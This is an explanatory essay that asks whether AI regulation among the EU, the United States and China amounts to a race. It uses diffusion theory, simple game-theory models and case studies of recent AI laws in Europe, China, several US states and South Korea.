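# Is AI regulation a race? Competition, borrowing and learning between countries

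## What people mean by a race in AI regulation

AI regulation consists of the laws, executive orders, technical standards and official guidelines through which governments control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most international debate about it concerns the European Union, the United States and China. Politicians, executives and scholars often describe AI policy as a contest that one of these three will win by being first or fastest. The question is how accurate this "race framing" is.

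People use the word "race" for several things. Stanford FSI's *Global Competition for AI Regulation, or a Framework for AI Diplomacy?*, written about a year after ChatGPT launched, describes a race for technological leadership that had spread to rule-setting. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes companies and states competing to be first in both innovation and regulation. Others use "race" for the fear that governments will remove their rules to keep AI firms happy. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false.

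### Three claims in one word

A race in the ordinary sense needs a finish line and rivals who want the same prize. Whoever finishes first must gain something by being first, and everyone else must lose.

The race to build the strongest AI (the technology race, for short) is between companies as much as countries. Csernatoni reports private AI investment of $47.4 billion in the United States in 2022, against $13.4 billion in China, the next-highest spender. The competitors want profit, economic weight and military strength. The finish line is harder to identify. It would have to be a level of capability whose first owner could keep the others from reaching it, or could gain so much from it that later arrivals no longer mattered. Human-level machine intelligence is the usual candidate. But if competitors can produce an AI model about as good a few months later, the leader is ahead but hasn't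 won. Regulation is outside this race and affects it only as a suspected handicap, and the claim that strict rules lose the race needs its own evidence.

Countries that race to write AI rules for others to follow are competing for influence. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha called this a "race to AI regulation". The race would have an end if foreign firms and governments eventually built their procedures around one rulebook and found it too expensive to switch. Moving first would then be an advantage, and latecomers would have to live with rules that somebody else wrote. Moving first gains a country much less if countries can keep different rules side by side, or revise theirs after watching what happens abroad. It may even be a disadvantage, since the first mover can't learn from others' mistakes. Csernatoni treats a global standard as a central aim of the EU's AI law but doubts that Europe's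 efforts alone will produce one.

The worry about regulating a technology too late is easily confused with the worry about falling behind other countries. Stanford FSI describes leaders who do not want to be late to regulate again, meaning late relative to the technology. A country can avoid that by acting in good time, whatever its rivals do, so this worry is little evidence of a race between countries.

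In a race to the bottom, each government loosens its rules because others have done so or might. The prize is investment that can move. A small calculation shows what has to be true. Suppose two countries both have strict rules, and the protection those rules give is worth *p* to each. A country that loosens alone gives up *p* but draws investment worth *s* away from the other:

- If both stay strict, each has *p*.
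- If one loosens, it has *s*, and the other keeps only *p* − *s*.
- If both loosen, the investment stays where it was and each has 0.

When *s* is larger than *p*, each country gains by loosening its rules, whatever the other does. Both loosen, and both end up worse off than they started. When *s* is smaller than *p*, neither has a reason to loosen. The argument therefore depends on how readily AI firms would move, or on how readily ministers believe they would. Even where the argument holds, "race" is an imprecise word, because there is no lasting winner and no finish short of having no rules.

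The claims also imply opposite policies. A government that believes in the rule-writing race should legislate early and thoroughly, while one that believes in a race to the bottom should expect to cut its rules. People have linked the same European law to both races. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents it as a law that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". European companies feared that it would put them at a disadvantage to American and Chinese rivals, and they won a delay of some of its rules, according to an Agence France-Presse survey, eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026).

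### The three national approaches

The EU has one general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. It sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and sets no rules for spam filters. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child abuse material, starts on 2 December 2026. The high-risk rules follow in December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, in August 2028.

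The United States has no general federal AI law. President Trump has relied on executive orders and voluntary pledges, as eNCA reports. A June 2026 order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most powerful AI models. In September, company heads signed an accord promising independent audits, with no penalty for falling short. Binding rules come mainly from the states. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the laws' main subjects. Colorado repealed its broader 2024 law on 14 May 2026, and the replacement applies from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The White House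 is trying to override many state laws, and Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court.

China also lacks a single AI law. Its regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issue separate measures for particular kinds of service. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku) traces measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI in 2022 and 2023, followed by labelling rules for AI-generated content in September 2025. Rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. They must file before the public launch, according to *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* (Chee, 2026). In January 2026 an amended Cybersecurity Law became the first national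 statute to cover AI.

Sun starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's description of the EU's approach as rights-oriented, the United States' as market-driven and China's as state-led. She also cites Wenlong Li's objection that such labels hide disagreements within each jurisdiction. In the United States, for example, the federal government is fighting with the states, and each side would describe "the American approach" differently.

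### How officials describe the contest

Mokry and Gurol (2024), in *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence*, studied how China, the United States and the EU each present their own role in governing AI worldwide. They used frame analysis, which examines how speakers define a problem and whom they put forward to solve it. They found that all three feel a need to position themselves in a "new race for leadership on AI regulation", and that this came before concrete ideas for coordinating the rules. The result was a flurry of proposals, and the three had only recently begun to reflect on why the world needed common rules.

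International AI governance was crowded in late 2023. President Xi Jinping launched China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October, and the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November. A year later, Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, complained of a web of competing initiatives and called for enforceable commitments instead of symbolic gestures.

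Frame analysis, however, studies how governments present their policies. A government may want a law for domestic reasons but justify it by talking of a race. Mokry and Gurol's finding is good evidence that officials use the race framing, but much weaker evidence that rivalry changed the content of their laws.

A newer study, *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026), reconstructs the stories that the three powers tell about AI in strategy papers and other government documents. It finds an intensifying race between the United States and China for AI leadership, which complicates the picture of three equal contestants. The EU is closer to a bystander, though it still strives to lead on norms and standards. The two studies are compatible if the race to write rules is treated as separate from the race to develop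 technology, which the EU mostly watches.

Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues also suggest that the powers may be competing for status. Status is like the prize in a race because only one jurisdiction can be the first to pass a comprehensive AI law, and the Commission still advertises the EU's law as the first. But being first does not make other jurisdictions adopt that law.

### How one country's rules affect another's

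Similar rules appear in China, the EU and the United States. The second part of the University of Turku series gives the example of labelling AI-generated content, which Chinese measures and the AI Act require and various American states have proposed. Whether China or the EU acted first depends on which dates one compares. Chinese labelling measures took effect in September 2025 and the EU's transparency rules in August 2026, but the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Even a clear order would not show that one government was reacting to another.

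Political scientists call such reactions policy diffusion, in which one government's choice of policy changes another's. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) examined the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century and distinguished four mechanisms behind it. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) looked for the same four mechanisms in the smoking restrictions of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000.

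Coercion means that a stronger government changes the incentives of a weaker one. For example, American states raised their drinking ages because they would otherwise have lost federal highway money.

Competition means that the payoff from one's choice depends on what a rival chooses. A petrol station, for example, cuts its price because the station across the road has cut its own. Shipan and Volden give the example of welfare, where a state that fears attracting poor people from its neighbours has a reason to keep its benefits low.

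In learning, a rival's choice changes a regulator's beliefs but not its payoffs. The simplest formal version is Bayesian updating, in which new evidence shifts an earlier estimate. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that content labels reduce fraud. A trial abroad has an 80 percent chance of showing an improvement if labels work, and a 20 percent chance of showing one by luck if they don't. A good result should then raise the regulator's estimate to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 percent.

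Emulation, which Shipan and Volden call imitation, is copying a rule because of which government has it. Their example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, without thinking about the landing.

Both papers acknowledge that the borders between these mechanisms are blurry. One study that Simmons and colleagues introduce found that rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that it didn't. These governments were learning, but fashion already influenced which evidence they accepted. Similar policies can also arise without any diffusion. Governments that face the same deepfakes may adopt the same labelling rules independently, and Simmons and colleagues treat this as the default explanation unless there is evidence of influence.

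Of the four mechanisms, only competition resembles a race. In coercion, a strong party pressures a weak one, and the outcome is hardly in doubt. In emulation, followers copy a leader and are content to let it stay ahead. Learning favors countries that act later, because they can wait for evidence. Whether AI regulation is a race therefore depends partly on which mechanism is at work.

Simmons and colleagues list the assumptions behind theories of competition, and these work well as a test of whether countries are competing. The policy must affect investment or exports, so that something tangible is at stake. Its effects must show fairly soon, because governments have limited patience. Officials must know which countries they compete with and what changing the rules would do. The pressure should come mainly from similar countries, since those are the rivals countries respond to most.

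AI regulation passes this test only in part. Something is at stake, because compliance costs money, but the effects are slow. The last high-risk rules of the AI Act will apply seven years after the Commission proposed them, so nobody can yet measure their effect on investment, and good information is scarce. As for peers, a start-up can choose between Paris, London and San Francisco, but very few firms can choose between California and Beijing, especially under American export controls. If governments are competing for mobile AI firms, the pressure should be stronger across the Atlantic than across the Pacific, although the talk of a race is mostly about China.

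Evidence from other fields suggests that competition affects policy, but unevenly. Developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their closest competitors had signed, and countries with economies similar to America's followed its 1986 tax reform most closely. Simmons and colleagues called the evidence on a race to the bottom in social spending "decidedly mixed". Shipan and Volden found that all four mechanisms helped spread smoking laws between cities. Larger cities were better at learning, less afraid of losing business to their neighbours and less inclined to imitate. Cities differ from superpowers, but if the pattern carries over at all, the EU, the United States and China should be among the governments least affected by competition.

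Colorado's legislature replaced a broad AI law with a narrower one, a change that is easy to misread as a step in a race to the bottom. Chee reports that the change has been seen as a response to industry complaints and to a federal executive order that threatened to withhold some funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. The complaints may have included a warning that firms would leave, which would be competition, but the threat to withhold funding is coercion, as it was with the highway money.

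## How competition between jurisdictions changes their rules

The best argument that AI regulation is a race begins with how easily AI products cross borders. A company can train an AI model in one country and sell access to it in a hundred others without sending any goods through customs. Governments also say openly that they are afraid of losing. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, cites a 2024 expert report for the president of the European Commission that criticised the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as too complex for a global AI competition with "winner takes most dynamics". In January 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14179 rescinded several of the Biden administration's AI safety measures. A shorter summary of the article, by the same authors, suggests that companies may take the order as an invitation to move operations to the United States.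 If companies can leave easily and governments fear that they will, each country's rules should depend heavily on other countries' rules.

Competition can push those rules in either direction, and each direction has its own conditions.

### Downward: companies threaten to leave

A race to the bottom can start when a company threatens to move unless a government drops a rule. The threat works only if the government believes it and moving would cost the company less than complying. Moving would also have to free the company from the rule, and often it wouldn't.

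The AI Act applies to any provider whose system has an impact on the EU market, wherever the provider is. A start-up that leaves Paris for San Francisco still has to comply if it wants French customers. Moving helps a company avoid only those rules that depend on where the work happens. For Google Books, Google scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use defence protected it, and showed the results to Europeans. Lancieri and colleagues see a similar gap in AI. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. Developers may therefore have a reason to train elsewhere.

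When a rule applies based on where a product is sold, a company can still threaten to keep its product out. Meta and Apple both held back AI releases from Europe, and Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. But carrying out this threat means giving up sales to some 450 million people. It is also hard to attribute these decisions to AI rules. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and brought its AI features to European iPhones in the spring of 2025.

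Ireland is a better example of the downward route. Lancieri and colleagues describe how it attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and then had growing reason to please them. Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives. However, these countries share a single market, and under the GDPR a company's lead regulator is the authority in the country where it has its main EU base. By choosing Dublin, a company also chose its privacy regulator for the whole EU. No such arrangement exists between the EU and the United States. Developers of general-purpose AI models also can't choose their regulator this way under the AI Act, because the Commission supervises them itself.

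### Upward: strict rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite pattern, which he called the California effect, in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress had allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Car makers wanted to sell in the largest state market, so they built cleaner cars. After that, strict rules elsewhere cost them little. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level.

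Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes how EU rules can spread without other governments doing anything. Companies follow the rules everywhere because making one product that meets the strictest rules is cheaper than making several different ones. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than other countries' rules, and they must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, making a separate version for each market must be impractical or too expensive.

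Apple's charging port meets all of these conditions. The EU required USB-C, and Apple has used it on every iPhone since the iPhone 15, including those sold elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues add another condition, that other governments must not mind. No government cared much about keeping Apple's old port, but many care a great deal about AI.

AI products only partly meet the last of Bradford's conditions. A developer chooses its training data once, and training a second model just for Europe would be costly. But the developer can show users in Europe a notice that they are talking to a machine and leave it out elsewhere, and a seller of recruitment software can prepare the AI Act's paperwork only for its European customers. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for rules about training and weak for rules about how people use the product.

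### Smuha's conditions for regulatory competition

The theory that competition can improve rules comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns competing for residents through their local policies. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, asks whether it could work for AI. The literature gives five conditions for a race to the top, and Smuha finds most of them doubtful:

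- Governments must be free to set their own rules. This holds, since no international body can overrule them on AI.
- Everyone must be able to see how well different rules work. The information exists, but it is so complicated that those who can afford specialised lawyers have a large advantage.
- Governments must be able to change course quickly. The EU, which has to get 27 member states to cooperate, cannot.
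- Companies and workers must be able to switch countries cheaply. Data centres are expensive to move, and many countries are tightening immigration.
- One country's rules must not do much harm to others. They might, for instance if a country exports an AI system whose damage falls only on foreigners.

The fourth condition matters for the downward route too. If companies can't move cheaply, governments have less reason to use strict rules to attract them, and less reason to fear that strict rules will drive them away.

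Smuha nevertheless thinks that the race to develop AI has set off a race to regulate it, because regulating first may benefit a country. Suppose country A passes strict rules and its companies learn to follow them. Exporters in country B must also follow them to sell in A, which is a cost that B's purely domestic companies don't bear, so the exporters lobby B to adopt the same rules for everyone. B does so, and its domestic companies have to catch up with A's companies.

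This argument assumes that A's market is large and open to trade, as Smuha acknowledges. It also assumes that B's exporters lobby at home. They could instead lobby A to weaken its rules, and if they succeed, A's early start will have led it to retreat. Technology companies have lobbied hard for weaker rules in Brussels.

In practice, Smuha found slow convergence and no ruthless race to the bottom. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted common AI principles in May 2019. A month later the G20, which includes the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a set based on them. Countries competed even inside such bodies. China and the United States, for example, fought over the leadership of a new international committee on AI standards. But most of the evidence concerned voluntary principles, which are easy to sign, and binding laws have since diverged much more.

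### A game between regulators and companies

Smuha's companies mostly react to rules. In the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, they also help to shape them. The simplest version has one government, which takes the rest of the world as given:

1. The government decides whether to regulate. It normally starts with conduct inside its borders, where it has staff and police and can enforce a rule cheaply.
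2. Companies comply, withdraw from the market or evade the rule. To evade it means to move the activity to a laxer country and keep supplying the same customers. This is hard for a car maker and easy for an online casino.
3. The government either puts up with the evasion or extends its law beyond its borders. A court once ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which obliges American companies to hand over such data wherever they keep it.

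The game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving the market. If companies expect the government to extend its law in the third step, they have little reason to move in the second. Lancieri and colleagues give this as one reason evasion is fairly rare even among digital companies.

The global version adds other governments. A company can now move to a lax country and share some of its gains with that country through jobs and exports, which encourages the country to stay lax. The paper describes this as a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. Governments can also now write rules that keep foreign companies out and favour local ones. If many governments extend their laws abroad, companies face overlapping duties and have to make different versions of their products, which raises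 prices or lowers quality.

Where this leads depends mainly on how far governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

| Arrangement | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Governments disagree, but adapting the product is cheap | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Separate rules are costly, and governments are close enough to compromise | Merger control |
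| One country's rules spread (Brussels effect) | Selling one product matters a lot, and other governments don't object | USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Content moderation |

The authors predict that AI regulation will be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think governments see AI as too important to let foreigners write the rules, and that some governments will accept worse AI models at home to gain on their rivals. They cite American limits on China's access to advanced chips and the subsidies governments use to compete for chip factories. As fragmentation becomes more expensive, groups of friendly countries may align some of their rules. The United States and Europe might do so partly to isolate China.

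The prediction is hard to test, because almost any future will contain some fragmentation and some cooperation. The game also doesn't quantify how strongly governments disagree or how much scale is worth. But it rules out worldwide harmonisation and a full Brussels effect, and so far neither has happened. An alliance of American and European regulators looks less likely now, since the authors themselves think Trump's 2025 order may be pushing the world towards fragmentation.

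### Two regulators

Competition can lead two countries into a race to the bottom even when both would be better off with strict rules. Suppose each country chooses strict or lax rules. Each gets 3 if both are strict and 2 if both are lax. If only one is lax, it gets 4 and the strict one gets 1. Each country does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

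This assumes that the lax country keeps everything it gains. In AI, some of the gain goes to other countries, because models, engineers and ideas move between them. Suppose that when only one country is lax, its advantage is worth 2, and a share *d* of that passes to its rival. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
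| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 1 + 2*d*, 4 − 2*d* |
| **A is lax** | 4 − 2*d*, 1 + 2*d* | 2, 2 |

If its rival is strict, a country gets 4 − 2*d* by being lax and 3 by being strict, so being lax is better only if *d* is below 0.5. If its rival is lax, it gets 2 by being lax and 1 + 2*d* by being strict, so the threshold is again 0.5. If a quarter of the advantage leaks (*d* = 0.25), a country that loosens alone gets 3.5, and the race to the bottom continues. If three quarters leak (*d* = 0.75), it gets only 2.5, and strict rules are the best choice whatever the other country does.

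The threshold depends on the payoffs. Suppose two strict countries get 4 each, perhaps because people use AI more when they trust it. Then even a small leak makes strict rules the best reply to a strict rival, but if *d* is below 0.5, lax rules are still the best reply to a lax one. Each country now wants to do what the other does, so they can settle on strict rules and get 4 each, or get stuck with lax rules and 2 each. Neither gains by loosening its rules while the other is strict, so each needs confidence that the other will stay strict. If *d* is above 0.5, strict rules are again best whatever the other country does.

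Nobody knows the real payoffs, so the example can't show whether governments are in a race to the bottom. It does show that a government can't conclude they are just because a lax country would gain something. The government also has to know how much of that gain would stay in the lax country, and how much the countries would gain by being strict together.

### Short races and long races

Time matters as well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race between developers, which could be companies or countries. Players earn a little at each step and win a large prize at the end. Cautious players pay for safety and move at normal speed. Reckless players skip it and move *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* a disaster wipes out their earnings. A third type starts cautiously and then copies its opponent's last move. Players tend to imitate whoever is doing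 best.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two cautious players share the prize, as do two reckless ones, but the reckless pair gets it *v* times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − *r*. Caution is therefore better for both players when *v*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, which is the same as *r* being greater than 1 − 1/*v*. But a reckless player who meets a cautious one takes the whole prize, so caution spreads only when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*v*).

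If reckless players are one and a half times as fast as careful ones, these thresholds are about 33 percent and 78 percent. When the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, players are careful even without regulation. Between the two thresholds, all players would be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, recklessness also spreads, but players do better on average when reckless, so enforcing caution makes them worse off. With more players, the range in which regulation helps grows, because it is more likely that at least one of them is reckless.

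In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize at the end, and cautious players usually win. But if disasters are unlikely, players may be more careful than is good for them, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take risks.

The simulations measure welfare by the players' average payoff. Some versions spread the harm from a disaster among the racers, but a fall in their payoffs is a poor reason to reject a rule that protects bystanders. The players are also developers, and a government that regulates them may have other aims. The result is still relevant to governments because it suggests that believing the race will end soon is enough to make racers reckless. But the winner of a short race also takes the whole prize, and a country that expects its rivals to catch up within months has much less reason to cut corners.

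### What happened to actual laws

Competition is a good explanation for a change in the law if officials had a particular rival in mind, companies could have escaped the old rule by leaving, and nothing at home would have produced the same change. Some governments may never propose a rule because they fear driving companies away, and this test misses these cases because they leave no record.

**China's generative AI measures.** The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for chatbots and similar services in April 2023. World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation* reports that the draft required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Meeting that requirement is close to impossible for a model that learns from the internet. The final text of July 2023 called only for developers to improve the quality and truthfulness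 of the data. It also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

Foreign competition probably played a part. China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and ChatGPT had appeared less than five months before the draft. But companies did not need to threaten to leave, and leaving wouldn't have helped them, since the measures cover services offered to the public in China. There was also a domestic reason. The Cyberspace Administration had issued the draft alone, but six other agencies co-signed the final text, including the ministries for economic planning, science and industry, which have more interest in growth than an internet regulator does. China still put political control ahead of competitiveness where the two conflicted. It kept the requirement that generated text reflect "socialist core values", although World Finance quotes the China analyst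 Wendy Chang as calling information control "a big Achilles heel" for Chinese AI developers.

Competition influenced the EU's AI Act before it was law. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed binding rules for the large AI models behind chatbots because they worried about their own start-ups. The compromise put the strictest duties only on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Philipp Hacker, an expert on AI regulation, told World Finance that negotiators feared a lower threshold would hinder European developers, and that there had been "a huge amount of lobbying" over it. The effects of lobbying and foreign competition are hard to separate here because the lobbyists' main argument was about foreign rivals.

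The Digital Omnibus on AI later postponed much of the Act. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months and those for AI inside regulated products by twelve. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June 2026, after agreeing the text with the Council, which represents the member states. The Council gave its final approval by 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the law took effect on 27 July.

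Supporters of the Omnibus spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness, but late technical standards were also a problem. A high-risk system that meets the official standards counts as complying with the Act, so companies were waiting for them to find out what to build. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), cites the delay in the standards in its second recital. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates.

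The missing standards explain the delay well, but not why the Omnibus also eased duties for smaller organisations, a change that ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes. Competitiveness is the more natural reason for that. However, a government in a race to the bottom would be expected to loosen the rules on the most contested technology first, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, days after the Omnibus took effect, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Omnibus also added new bans.

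Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Competition made the EU more willing to postpone its rules, but the EU has so far given up little of their substance.

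Doubts within Colorado about its AI law predated the pressure from Washington. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed it to June 2026. President Trump issued his order against state AI laws in December 2025, five months before Colorado repealed the law, and this may have sped up the change.

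Foreign competition explains very little of this. Polis worried about the effect on local technology companies and about different rules in every state, so the relevant rivals were states like Texas and Utah, not China. The law covered companies that did business in Colorado, so a company that moved its offices to Texas would still have had to comply unless it also gave up its Colorado customers.

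In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies had pressed him for the veto by appealing to the innovation race. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. When companies hinted that they might leave, Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, replied that it would cover anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

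A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The law is much weaker than SB 1047, in large part because of the companies' lobbying. Still, California had no such law before, and it passed this one while the federal government was deregulating and most of the industry was within the state's borders. If states were simply racing to the bottom, the state with the most to lose would have been among the last to act.

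South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring. Demand at home and the example of other countries explain the law better than competition in either direction does. Korea's market is too small for foreign companies to redesign their products around Korean rules, and its own developers, such as Naver, compete with much larger American ones, which is a reason to regulate lightly.

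Competition is easier to see in the penalties. Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, whereas the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to seven percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Korean government also promised at least a year without fines. Larger foreign companies must still appoint a representative in Korea, so that officials have somebody to hold responsible.

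## How regulators borrow from one another

South Korea requires AI-generated content to be labeled, much as China and the EU do. Fear of losing companies doesn't explain this requirement well. Officials also read each other's laws, and those who regulate later can improve on what earlier regulators wrote.

### How a rule travels

Borrowing usually starts when several countries face the same problem. Drafters in one country look at what the others have done, then copy a provision, adapt it or decide against it. If anyone later checks how the rules worked, the results may reach the other countries. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023) had this last step in mind when they called the EU's and China's rules experiments that other governments could learn from, in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*.

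The early steps are easiest to see in China. For *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) worked backwards from the texts of two early rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media, and talked to advisers who helped draft them. Both rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has long experience of controlling online content but few AI specialists, so it consults outsiders, sometimes more than a hundred for a single rule, and asks some of them to write passages.

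During China's consultations on recommendation algorithms, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms that city agencies used. The final rule created a registry of algorithms, whose public entries, much like New York's, briefly describe what each algorithm does and how. But New York's directory helps citizens monitor their government, while China's registry covers companies, and the state collects far more information from them than it publishes. Sheehan treats New York's directory as only a possible inspiration. China already had registries for everything from construction projects to blockchains, and the legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for one for algorithms in 2016.

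Other parts of the same rule originated in China. The rule protects delivery workers scheduled by algorithms, and advisers told Sheehan that a 2020 exposé in a Chinese magazine prompted this protection. But the exposé relied on Chinese sociologists who had built on American research.

Europe's influence is clearest in data protection. When China's legislature took up a draft Personal Information Protection Law in October 2020, officials said they had drawn on the practice of other countries and international bodies, including the EU. Like the GDPR, the law lets people refuse important decisions that a machine has made alone. It also lets them ask for an explanation, and the recommendation rule of December 2021 repeats that right, so a partly European idea entered Chinese AI regulation through a privacy law.

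### Telling learning from copying

Learning, which follows evidence, and emulation, which follows prestige, can produce the same text, and so can competition. But they should leave different traces.

| Evidence | Learning | Emulation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drafters cite | Foreign results, such as complaints or evaluations | The foreign law itself, or its reputation | Companies and investment at risk |
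| What they copy | The parts that worked | Whole passages, including parts that don't fit | The level of strictness, in any wording |
| When they act | Once there are results | Soon after a prominent law passes | Soon after a rival changes its rules |
| What they do if the foreign rule fails | Change or drop their own | Keep it | Wait for the rival to move |

Drafting records are the best evidence of borrowing, but governments rarely publish enough of them, so researchers often compare the texts of laws instead. A shared provision is stronger evidence of copying if drafters would be unlikely to write it independently. For example, New York, California and China all require providers of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, to tell at least some users that the chatbot isn't human. Suppose that drafters who had copied a foreign law would include this duty 95 percent of the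 time, and drafters who had never seen one would include it 80 percent of the time. If the probability of copying was 50 percent before the comparison, the match raises it only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent.

New York and California also both chose three hours as the interval between reminders, while China chose two. Suppose that drafters who copy keep such a number 90 percent of the time, and that independent drafters choose the same number 10 percent of the time. A match would then raise the probability of copying from 50 to 90 percent. An unusual number or a shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a page of common principles.

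Dates can rule out a supposed case of borrowing. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) cites the Philippines as a country that wrote the GDPR's right to be forgotten into its own law, but the Philippine law dates from 2012 and the GDPR from 2016. If the idea came from Europe, the EU's 1995 data protection directive is the more likely source.

### What national AI strategies reveal

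In *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026), the policy scholar J.P. Singh notes that more than 70 countries have published AI strategies since 2016. He argues that these documents show countries learning from and influencing one another, which headlines about a two-country race leave out.

The underlying paper appeared in the journal *International Affairs* in 2026. A conference version, by Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, covers 53 countries, the EU and six UN-linked organisations. The method, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. Suppose a strategy is 70 percent about research and 30 percent about ethics, and "laboratory" makes up 4 percent of the research topic and 0.1 percent of the ethics topic. The word should then make up 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 ×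 0.1 = 2.83 percent of the strategy. The program is given only the word counts and estimates the topics and mixtures that best explain them.

The results depend on how many topics the researchers ask for, so Singh and colleagues ran the program many times with different settings and merged about 2,400 candidate topics into 18. They measure the difference between two documents with the Hellinger distance, √(1 − Σ√(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)), where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of topic *i* in each. The distance is 0 when the documents have the same mix of topics and 1 when they have no topics in common. If one strategy is 80% one topic and 20% another, and a second strategy has the reverse, they are 0.45 apart.

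The largest cluster contains the EU, most of its members and a few others, such as Singapore and Uganda. Spain shares a topic with much of Latin America, and the World Bank shares one with several developing countries. China, the United States and Canada each have a topic to themselves. Canada's inclusion suggests that having a separate topic has little to do with being a superpower. Apart from the EU's influence on its members, the team found it hard to detect leading countries' influence on others. An earlier study by Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023), in the *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, compared national strategies to outfits that governments put together from a shared wardrobe.

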